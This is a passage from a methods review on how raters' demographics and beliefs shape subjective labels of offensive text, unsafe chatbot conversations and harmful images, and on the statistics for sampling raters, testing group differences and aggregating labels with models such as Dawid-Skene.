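In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) compared raters' identities with their beliefs. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts had anti-Black content, five were in African American English (a group of dialects spoken mostly by Black Americans), and five had swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone.

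The table compares how well each characteristic predicts a rater's average offensiveness rating of the five anti-Black posts. The paper reports gender and race differences of 0.32 and 0.30 standard deviations, which the last column converts to shares of variation using group sizes.

| Characteristic | Effect on rated offensiveness | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower | 26% |
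| Belief that hate speech does harm | Higher | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | Lower | 16% |
| Conservative politics | Lower | 14% |
| Being a woman | Higher | 2.5% |
| Being Black | Higher | 1% |

Raters' beliefs predict these ratings far better than their gender or race does, but the comparison is biased in favour of beliefs. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality, and some of the posts express similar opinions, so the scale and the ratings partly measure the same thing. Raters may also have adjusted their answers about their beliefs to match the ratings they had just given.

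Whether conservative or liberal raters found a post more offensive depended on the post. Conservatives found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Because the difference between the groups varies by post, a single correction for politics would not work.

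White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, although Sap and colleagues had predicted that White raters would find it more offensive. In the second study, raters with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the paper reports no significant effect of race, gender or politics on those ratings. That study had fewer raters and measured each attitude with a single question, so it may have missed small effects.

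### Unsafe chatbot conversations

Safety raters judge more than offensiveness. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 of them for careless work. In the other part, 173 people in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

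Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made a conversation unsafe. About 33% of the individual verdicts in the smaller set were "unsafe". In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations (30% that only the experts considered unsafe and 4% that only the majority did). The experts had helped define the safety rules, so this gap may reflect their knowledge of those rules as well as different values.

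Demographic differences are harder to establish. Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, but White raters did by two others. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) analysed the smaller set and described its demographic signal as weak.

By contrast, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that combinations of race, gender and age play a major role in both parts of the dataset, and that their effects depend on how harmful the conversation is. These findings are compatible, because opposite effects within a broad group can cancel out. But dividing the smaller set's remaining 104 raters by five racial groups, three age groups and two genders leaves an average of fewer than four people per combination, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of a combination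 from its members' individual opinions.

### Harmful images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, designed a larger dataset, DIVE, to study such combinations. They divided 637 raters into 30 groups of similar size by gender, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

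| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater | 57% | 53% |
| A woman gives a higher score than a man | 55% | 52% |
| A rater aged 18 to 27 gives a higher score than one aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Each figure would be 50% if the groups did not differ. If the ratings follow a bell curve, 57% corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations and 55% to about 0.18. The age difference was statistically significant but far too small to matter in practice. The gaps narrowed when people judged harm to others, so some of the disagreement came from differences in personal reactions.

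Rastogi and colleagues conclude that narrower groups agree more than broad ones. The group association index supports this for some groups. It was 1.12 for all Black raters, but 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43. However, it was 0.83 for Latino and East Asian raters aged 44 or over, who agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

Small differences can still change which images a company removes. The researchers repeatedly drew a panel of five raters from one group and a comparison panel of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the comparison panels usually passed.

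### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist.

| Dialect | Sexist by majority | Lowest and highest rate among the three raters | All three raters agreed |
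|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 42.7% | 36.7% to 49.2% | 62.2% |
| Egyptian | 34.5% | 32.4% to 36.2% | 70.5% |
| Moroccan | 49.2% | 33.2% to 55.3% | 65.2% |

Each group labelled only comments in its own dialect, so researchers can't tell whether Moroccans are quicker than Egyptians to see sexism or the Moroccan comments were more sexist. The three Moroccan raters also differed from each other by 22 percentage points, more than the 15-point gap between the Moroccan and Egyptian majority labels. If raters from all three countries labelled some of the same comments, researchers could separate the raters' effect from that of the comments.

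In ArMIS, an older dataset that Bazaid and Zubiaga describe, three people who differed in gender and religiosity labelled the same 964 tweets. Their judgements of misogyny differed systematically, but with only three people, nobody can tell whether gender, religiosity or personal opinion caused the difference.

The new labels are more informative about how a language model's judgements differ from those of local raters. The researchers examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra labelled sexist but most of the raters and two smaller Arabic models did not. Of these, 35 told women how to dress or behave on religious grounds, and all three of their raters had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra made these errors even though its prompt contained the raters' own definition of sexism. Six of the nine raters were men and all nine were aged 20 to 31, so a different local panel might have agreed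 with the model more often.

### Preferences between AI answers

People can disagree about which AI answer is better even when neither is offensive or unsafe. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 English speakers, including samples that match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so researchers can compare ratings between groups and within them.

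The researchers encouraged participants to raise controversial and value-laden topics, and gave them no rules about what makes an answer good. These choices make disagreement easier to study, but people would probably disagree less about routine requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, argues that standard ways of collecting preferences leave models unable to learn some of them. This can happen when the answers on offer are too similar. Suppose that a reward model gives each answer a score w·z, where z lists the answer's features and w their weights. The choice between answers A and B then depends on

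sA − sB = w·(zA − zB)

When raters choose between two equally formal answers, their choice doesn't show whether they prefer formality. One group may strongly prefer formal answers and another may dislike them, but researchers could miss this difference if the answers in every comparison were equally formal. A dataset of preferences therefore needs varied answers as well as varied raters.

Community Alignment treats the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step before deciding how to combine or limit them. It does not recommend that AI systems follow every preference.

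### Which differences recur

| Difference | Where it appeared | Where it was absent or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters report more offence or harm than White raters | Reddit comments, anti-Black posts, generated images | Posts in African American English |
| Women report more offence or harm than men | Anti-Black posts, generated images | Reddit comments |
| Older raters report more offence than younger ones | Reddit comments | Generated images |
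| Conservatives report less offence than liberals | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing or in African American English |

The most consistent difference is between Black and White raters, though it is always modest. It was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for Reddit comments and 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations for anti-Black posts and images.

Evidence on gender is more mixed. According to Xu and Jurgens, Biester and colleagues (2022) found no consistent effect of raters' demographics on judgements of word similarity, sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and Jurgens suggest that identity matters less for tasks with little social content. But social content alone does not determine where gender matters, because POPQUORN found no gender difference for offensive comments, which have a lot of social content, and Xu and Jurgens also cite a study that found gender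 differences in the analysis of grammar.

Age may matter more for text than for images. Xu and colleagues compared five datasets and found that age had the largest demographic coefficient in three, including one in which 17,172 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments. This ranking is only a rough guide, because the estimated effect of age evidently depends on how researchers group ages and fit the model. Xu and colleagues' coefficient for age in the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings was 1.35, while the largest age gap in Pei and Jurgens' analysis of the same ratings was about 0.5.

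Lived experience is the least measured of the possible explanations for these group differences. DICES and DIVE used demographic groups as a substitute for it. More direct evidence comes from a study, cited by Xu and Jurgens, in which community members labelled gang-related posts differently from academic raters. Being Black or a woman is at best a rough indication of whether someone has received racist abuse or moderated a forum. If a dataset recorded such experiences, researchers could test whether they explain the demographic gaps.

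### What a classifier learns from one group's ratings

In Pei and Jurgens' regression, a White man aged 18 to 25 with a high school education gives the Reddit comments an average offensiveness rating of 1.89, while an otherwise similar Black man gives them 2.18. A classifier that perfectly predicted White raters' averages would underestimate offensiveness for Black raters by about 0.29 points.

Pei and Jurgens also conclude that Ruddit, an existing dataset of Reddit comments with offensiveness scores, may largely reflect White people's views. Their 1,500 comments came from Ruddit, and its scores correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White raters, but at only about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian raters.

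Much of this gap could come from the number of raters. If the panel had the same racial makeup as the United States, each comment had six or seven ratings from White people but only one or two from Black people. Averages of so few ratings are noisier, which lowers their correlations. Even if Ruddit matched both groups' views equally well, the correlation for Black raters would be about 0.42 with one rating per comment and 0.52 with two, by the Spearman-Brown formula. The difference in average ratings is therefore better evidence of a problem than the difference in correlations.

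Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a classifier that many websites use to detect toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers suggest that the classifier underestimates the toxicity of these posts, but correlations measure how similarly the posts are ranked, not whether the scores are too low overall.

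Rastogi and colleagues compared their panel with raters trained in safety policy and two automatic image filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters and both filters all passed 68% of the images in the bias category, compared with 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. Judged against the panel's ratings, all three missed a large share of the biased images.

The way the researchers chose the images partly explains this result for the policy raters. They favoured images whose six existing labels were evenly split between safe and unsafe. One "unsafe" label always came from the person who submitted the image, so an even split meant that three of the five policy raters had called it safe. The automatic filters were not used to select the images, so their misses are stronger evidence that current filters fail to detect bias that a varied panel of people would notice.

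## Choosing raters and testing whether a group difference is real

Two groups' ratings may differ because their members hold different opinions. They may also differ because of how researchers recruited the raters, what they asked, and how the raters used the scale. Researchers can easily prevent some of these problems while planning a study, but can't fix them afterwards.

### Whose judgement the labels should represent

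A model that predicts public worry about nuclear power needs raters who resemble the public, but a harassment filter may need raters from a narrower group. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them.

A larger sample does not correct for recruiting from the wrong population. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) warns against small samples by showing that results from subsamples approach those of the full sample as the number of raters grows. But this happens with any sample, so it can't show that the full sample resembles the users whose preferences matter.

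Researchers must also decide whether to ask raters for their own view, which is called descriptive labelling, or to have them learn a written rule and apply it even if they disagree with it, which is called prescriptive labelling. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
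|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The first group's kappa is low because one label was much more common than the other, so chance would have produced about 67% agreement. The short definition did not raise agreement, which suggests those raters still relied on their own views. Labels collected with a brief definition may therefore neither follow a consistent rule nor come from an open survey of opinion.

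Descriptive labels show which items divide people and how many users would accept a decision. But a representative picture takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item, and low agreement may reflect either honest differences or mistakes. Prescriptive labels suit a platform that has to enforce one policy. Disagreement then suggests that raters misread the rule or that it has a gap, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it. However, whoever writes the rule decides whose view counts, and raters who consistently apply a biased rule will still agree with each other.

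Research on differences of opinion needs descriptive labels, because groups that still differ after training on a written rule may only be interpreting the rule differently.

### How many raters each group needs

If a group makes up 13% of the population, a random panel of 30 people contains about four of its members on average (30 × 0.13 = 3.9). About one such panel in twelve contains one or none.

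Now suppose that the group's average rating of an item differs from everyone else's by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the larger gaps in ratings of offensive text. The number of raters needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. A test with the panel of 30 would detect this gap only about 9% of the time, which is barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

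A random sample would need about 1,350 people to include 175 members of the group. Oversampling, which means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population, requires far fewer people. A panel of 350 split evenly between the group and everyone else has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, while a random panel of 350 would include only about 46 members of the group and have a 47% chance.

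To estimate the average for the whole population, researchers must undo the oversampling with weights:

population mean = 0.13 × group mean + 0.87 × mean of everyone else

Weighting an oversampled group back to its population share makes the population mean less precise. The 350 raters estimate it about as well as 226 randomly chosen people would. An analyst who forgets the weights would train a model as if the group made up half the population.

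Researchers can rarely oversample every combination of characteristics. Recruiting 175 raters for each of the 30 groups in the DIVE image dataset would have required 5,250 people instead of 637.

### What more items and partial pooling can repair

The figure of 175 applies to a comparison on a single item. If each rater judges many items, researchers can compare the groups' averages over all of them. Let the variance within each group be 1, with a share ρ due to raters' general levels. The variance of one rater's average over m items is then

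ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

Multiplying this by 175 gives the number of raters needed in each group. The table uses ρ = 0.4 because Davani and colleagues attributed about 40% of the variation in offensiveness ratings to differences between individuals.

| Items per rater | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 175 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 40 | 73 |
| Unlimited | 70 |

A rater's slips and opinions about particular items average out over many items, but the rater's general severity does not. So beyond about ten items per rater, extra items barely reduce the number of raters needed. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* similarly recommends that teams with little money ask each rater to judge fewer items and recruit more raters for each item.

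A rater's general severity matters less when researchers are testing whether groups rank items differently, because they can compare each answer with that rater's own average. With this comparison, detecting that the gap between groups on one item is 0.3 larger than the average gap takes about 105 raters per group (175 × 0.6).

Many studies have hundreds of items but only a few raters from each group per item. Partial pooling estimates all the gaps together and pulls each one towards the average gap:

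estimated gap = average gap + w × (observed gap − average gap)

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here τ² is the variance of the true gaps across items, and v is the sampling variance of the observed gap. Suppose the average gap is zero and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 4 raters from one group and 26 from the other, v is about 0.29 and w is 0.24, so an observed gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.19. With 175 raters per group, w is 0.89 and the same gap shrinks only to 0.71.

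Shrinkage keeps researchers from taking the most extreme of several hundred noisy gaps at face value. But if the true gap on this item is 0.8, an estimate of 0.19 misses most of it. Partial pooling also can't correct the estimate if the four members are unlike the rest of their group, for example because all four are students.

### More items or more raters per item

A study that collects 5,000 ratings can get 5 ratings for each of 1,000 items or 100 for each of 50. Recent simulations have tested which split best detects when one model predicts human ratings better than another.

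In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted probability distributions to real ratings and used them to simulate answers from a human panel and two models. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the panel's, and model B's from a slightly distorted one. A was therefore better by design, and a large enough test set should have shown this. When they scored models by the average distance between the model's mean and the panel's mean, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to show this. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the panel, adding items helped more than adding raters.

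Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to ratings by category. In all five datasets, at least one way of scoring needed only 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Other ways of scoring the same data needed more ratings, so this is a best case. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise using more items when a model only has to match the majority vote, and more raters per item when it has to match the range of opinion. They think the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

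Both simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real datasets in two ways. One method drew new raters for each item, and the other kept each rater's answers to different items together. Model B was model A with 30% of its answers randomly altered. The table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the difference.

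| Data and score | New raters for each item | Each rater's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, distance from the panel's answers | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Chatbot safety, majority vote | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Toxic comments, distance from the panel's answers | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
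| Toxic comments, majority vote | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

The second row does not show that the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With only 20% of model B's answers altered, the majority vote on chatbot safety needed 25,000 ratings under the first method, and 50,000 were not enough under the second. As in the table of items per rater, this is because a severe rater raises the ratings of every item they judge, so 5,000 ratings from 40 people contain less information than 5,000 from 5,000 people.

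These figures are rough guides, because real models that perform worse make systematic mistakes rather than random ones. They also cover only one panel. To find out which model better predicts the ratings of each of two groups, researchers need enough raters from each group.

The number of raters needed also depends on what a model should learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on soft labels, which are the proportions of raters who chose each answer. Each pair of sentences had 100 judgements, and Kohli retrained the models on samples of 3 to 100 of them. About 10 raters per pair gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the proportions, but learning which pairs people disagree about took 20 to 50. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) found that estimates of how polarised a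 group's ratings are became only slightly more stable beyond 20 raters per item.

For subjective items, 20 raters per item from each group of interest is a reasonable starting point, but that is far too few to establish a gap of 0.3 standard deviations on any single item.

### What to record about raters

Pandita and colleagues could use only a few datasets because most public ones don't identify which ratings came from the same person. Recording an anonymous identifier for each rater takes almost no effort, and most of the tests below depend on it.

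In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how papers on natural language processing describe their raters. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Its output matched the researchers' reference labels about as closely as two people's labels matched each other.

| Detail | Tasks for which the paper gives it |
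|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Labelling guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

The search favoured papers that emphasise human labelling, so the rates across all papers may be lower. Studies that used raters to evaluate a model gave fewer details than studies that built datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting all the details in the table, along with pay, quality checks and the number of raters per item. For subjective tasks, they also recommend reporting raters' age, gender, country and political orientation where relevant, but warn against collecting sensitive information that isn't needed.

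To investigate a group difference, researchers also need to know the recruitment platform, the language version, the order of the items and how long each answer took.

### When groups use the scale differently

Some people prefer the ends of a scale, some stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement they are given. These habits, called response styles, can differ between groups. For example, two groups could hold identical views of three hazards but rate them differently because one group gives more extreme answers.

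| Hazard | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | −40 | −60 | −20 |
| Vaccination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear power | +40 | +60 | +20 |

The difference between the groups varies by item, so it looks like a group-by-item difference, even though both groups rank the hazards identically. Researchers can check for this by standardising each rater's answers (subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation). Standardising removes the difference here, but a difference would remain if only one group feared vaccination more than nuclear power.

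Standardising also removes real differences in overall level, because someone who finds the world more dangerous ends up with the same mean as everyone else. Researchers can keep those differences by adding anchor items that both groups should judge alike, such as a plainly polite comment. If one group also rates the anchors higher, the difference more likely comes from how that group uses the scale. Asking raters which of two items is riskier avoids the scale but gives no information about overall level.

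### When a question or item changes meaning

Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same quality in the same way in every group. Testing it requires several questions about the same quality. For perceived risk, they might ask how dangerous a technology is, how much it worries the rater and how strictly the government should regulate it. The model for question j is

answer = νj + λj × perceived risk + error

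Researchers test three conditions in order:

1. The same questions belong together in both groups (configural invariance).
2. Each λj is equal across groups, so a given change in perceived risk changes the answer by the same amount (metric invariance).
3. Each νj is also equal, so people who perceive the same risk give the same answer on average (scalar invariance).

At each step, researchers check whether forcing the values to be equal makes the model fit clearly worse. Comparing group averages requires the third condition. If people in one country favour regulating everything, that country's νj for the regulation question will be higher, and an average over the three questions will exaggerate how much risk its people perceive. Researchers can then drop that question or let its νj differ between groups.

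The test can't detect a shift that affects all the questions equally, because such a shift looks exactly like a real difference in perceived risk. It also requires more than one question per item, and most of the datasets discussed so far use only one to measure perceived risk or offensiveness.

Differential item functioning is the corresponding problem for a single item. It occurs when people from two groups have the same general level but still tend to answer that item differently. For labels such as "offensive", researchers can fit

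log-odds of "offensive" = b0 + b1θ + b2G + b3θG

where θ is the rater's severity on the other items, and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If b2 is not zero, equally severe raters from the two groups differ in how readily they call this comment offensive. If b3 is not zero, the size of that difference depends on how severe the raters are.

Such an item is faulty in an exam, but in a study of opinion it may be the finding, for example if only one group recognises a phrase as a slur. The test therefore identifies items to investigate but does not explain why the groups differ on them. It also judges each item against the rest of the list, so if most items were mistranslated in the same direction, the few good translations would look odd.

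Researchers who suspect a translation problem can have a second translator translate the text back into the original language, then compare the result with the original. A stronger check randomly assigns bilingual people to rate either the original or the translation. If the two groups' ratings differ by about as much as the two countries' ratings do, the wording probably explains the gap. If they barely differ, the wording is an unlikely cause, although bilingual people may understand a translation better than other raters do.

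### Platform, pay and careless answers

If all the German raters are students in a laboratory and all the Greek raters are paid workers on an online marketplace, no statistical model can separate the effect of country from that of recruitment. Researchers need to recruit some raters from each country through each channel so that they can compare countries within a channel and channels within a country. Pay can also distort the comparison, since the same fee in dollars may be generous in one country and poor in another, and badly paid raters have more reason to hurry.

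Careless answers can also create a group difference. If a share c of a group answers at random, the group's mean for an item becomes

(1 − c) × careful raters' mean + c × midpoint of the scale

If a fifth of a group's raters are careless and their ratings average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, a comment that careful raters rate 4.5 will average 4.2, and one they rate 1.2 will average 1.56. The group would seem less bothered by the worst comments and more bothered by harmless ones than a careful group with the same opinions.

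Repeated items, implausibly fast answers and questions with an instructed answer ("choose 4 here") help identify careless raters. Researchers should set the exclusion criteria before they look at group differences, and report the gap with and without the excluded raters. Disagreeing with the majority is a bad criterion, because using it also excludes people with minority opinions.

### Testing the difference with a multilevel model

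A multilevel model (the mixed model used earlier to split up the variance) can test for differences in level and in ranking at the same time. In the R package lme4, it is

rating ~ group + (1 + group | item) + (1 | rater)

The first term estimates the average gap between groups. The second lets that gap vary from item to item, which provides the τ² for partial pooling. The third accounts for severe and lenient raters. To test for a group-by-item difference, researchers replace the second term with (1 | item) and check whether the model fits clearly worse. They can also add terms for platform, language version and age.

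Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show why the model should keep items separate. If women find one comment more toxic than men do and another less toxic, pooling the ratings can hide both differences.

Testing claims about types of culture requires many countries as well as many raters. A survey of 500 Germans and 500 Greeks can show that the two countries differ, but not that individualism causes the difference, because they also differ in climate, wealth and much else.

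### Shuffled labels and many comparisons

Shuffling group labels tests a difference without assuming that ratings are independent or follow a bell curve. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) keep each rater's answers intact, randomly reassign the demographic profiles among the raters, and recalculate the measure of agreement after each shuffle. If few of the shuffled values are as extreme as the original value, chance is an unlikely explanation. A test for gender in a study of several countries should shuffle only within countries, so that each country keeps its mix of men and women.

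Their p-value counts only the shuffles on the same side of the median as the real value. A cut-off of 0.05 would therefore flag about 10% of groups that don't differ, and doubling the p-value corrects this.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also compare real groups with random ones, but they use a t-test to check whether the average of the random values equals the observed value. More shuffles make that average more precise, so with enough of them any difference becomes significant. One of their significant results is −0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1. They first tried a permutation test, which Prabhakaran and colleagues use, but it required too much computation.

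Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. For m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Only the differences before that point count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the differences with the k smallest p-values as significant.

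For p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, four results are significant without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for differences worth a second study, and Holm suits a claim that someone will act on. Neither method helps if researchers tried 30 groupings and corrected only for the five they published.

### Whether a sample shares one set of answers

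The tests above start from known groups. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986. It starts from people's answers and is used to test whether a sample shares a single set of answers. It assumes that one set of culturally correct answers exists, that people answer independently, and that the questions cover one topic at a similar level of difficulty.

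In the basic version for yes-or-no questions, rater i knows the shared answer with probability Di, called the rater's competence, and otherwise guesses. Two raters then give the same answer with probability

P(match) = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/2

which rearranges to DiDj = 2P(match) − 1. Agreement between raters can therefore reveal how much each of them knows, even though nobody has the correct answers. Suppose that A and B match on 70% of questions, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 65%. The three products are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, so

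DA² = 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64

A's competence is 0.8, so B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.6. To estimate the correct answers, the model weights each rater's vote by ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], where D is the rater's competence. The weights are about 2.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.4 for C, so B and C narrowly outvote A when they agree on a different answer.

With more raters, factor analysis finds the competences that best fit all the pairs. For ratings on a scale, correlations between raters replace the matches. If everyone draws on the same answers, one factor should account for nearly all the agreement. Researchers usually accept a single consensus if the first factor's eigenvalue (the amount of agreement it accounts for) is at least three times the second's and nobody has a negative competence. More recent work suggests a stricter ratio, perhaps five to one. When a consensus exists, small panels are enough.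 With an average competence of 0.5, 29 people can determine the answers to 95% of the questions with high confidence.

The eigenvalue rule can miss large differences between groups. Suppose that a panel contains two groups of equal size, and that raters correlate at a within a group and at b across groups. Leaving noise aside, the ratio of the eigenvalues is

(a + b) / (a − b)

The ratio reaches 3 when b is half of a. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the two groups would count as one culture under the rule, although their averages would correlate at only 0.5 even with unlimited raters.

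Small groups are even easier to miss. If 13 of 100 raters belong to a minority, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.04, the ratio is about 6.8, so the panel passes even the stricter rule although the two groups' average ratings correlate at only 0.1. The model would estimate the minority's competence at about 12% of the majority's and give their answers very little weight. That may be reasonable when some people know more than others, such as about which local plants are edible, but for ratings of offensiveness or risk it wrongly treats a minority opinion as a lack of knowledge.

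Response styles can also create a false consensus. If most comments in a set are harmless, raters who answer "not offensive" to everything will agree even if they haven't read the comments. A failed test is ambiguous too, because the ratio can be low when raters are split between two sets of answers, when they are careless, or when the questions have no shared answer.

The second factor helps to tell these cases apart. If most members of one group have positive values on it and most members of the other have negative values, the sample probably contains two sets of answers. Researchers can shuffle the group labels to test whether the split is larger than chance would produce, and then estimate a separate set of answers for each group. If the split matches no recorded group, they can use newer versions of the model that allow several sets of answers.

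## Models that predict individual raters or the spread of ratings

Cultural consensus theory estimates answers only to questions that people have already answered. To predict reactions to new comments or faces, a model also needs a description of each item, and its designers must decide how to treat disagreement in the training data.

Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and sorted the models into three families: those that assume one hidden true answer, those that give each rater a separate output, and those that give each rater a learned vector. They also classified models by what they predict (one consensus, each rater, each group or the whole distribution) and by how much information raters share. Models with full pooling use one function for all raters, while models with no pooling learn each rater separately. Xu and Jurgens found that the most successful models use partial pooling,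 which lies between these extremes.

| Model | Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden true answer | Each item has one correct label, and disagreement is error | Several labels per item, with rater identifiers |
| One output per rater | Raters share a reading of the text but judge it differently | Many labels from each rater |
| One vector per rater | Raters differ in a limited number of ways | Some labels from each rater |
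| Distribution of ratings | The spread depends on the item, whoever rates it | Several ratings per item, without identifiers |
| Clusters of raters | Raters fall into a few groups with similar views | Raters who labelled some of the same items |

### One true answer and fallible raters

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for estimating how often people make mistakes in compiling patient records when the patients' true responses are unknown. The model resembles cultural consensus theory, but uses a table of error rates for each rater instead of a single competence score. For each true answer, the table gives the probability that the rater will choose each label.

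If raters err independently, then for an item with labels from raters A, B and C,

P(true answer is c) ∝ p(c) × P(A's label | c) × P(B's label | c) × P(C's label | c)

where p(c) is the share of items whose true answer is c. The error rates would be easy to calculate if the true answers were known, and the true answers would be easy to estimate if the error rates were known. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm therefore alternates between the two. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, start it from the majority vote, as in this invented example with 20 comments.

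| Number of comments | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| 2 | Not | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| 2 | Offensive | Not | Offensive | Offensive |
| 4 | Not | Not | Offensive | Not |
| 6 | Not | Not | Not | Not |

The majority vote makes ten comments offensive and ten harmless, so p(c) is 0.5 for each answer. A and B each recognise 80% of the offensive comments and never call a harmless one offensive. C recognises all ten, but also calls four of the ten harmless comments offensive, a false alarm rate of 40%. For each of those four comments, the next step compares

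offensive: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02

not offensive: 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20

The probability that the comment is offensive is 0.02/0.22, or 9%. Repeating both steps until the numbers stop changing raises this probability only to 17% and puts C's false alarm rate at 36%. The faster version by Sinha and colleagues rounds every probability to 0 or 1, so it labels the four comments harmless.

Suppose the four comments contain a slur against C's community, and A and B don't recognise the slur. C is then the most attentive of the three and would give the same answers next month, but the model can represent C's consistent opinion only as a tendency to raise false alarms. The model's estimate of the truth depends on who is in the majority, so if a second person who answers exactly like C replaced A, the model would classify the same comments as offensive, and B would appear to miss 43% of offensive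 comments.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured this effect with simulated raters. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As they raised the share of items on which the groups held opposite opinions, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods recovered fewer of the minority's true answers. This follows from the design, because if the groups disagree on 40% of items, a method that recovers the majority's answers perfectly is right about the minority on only 60%.

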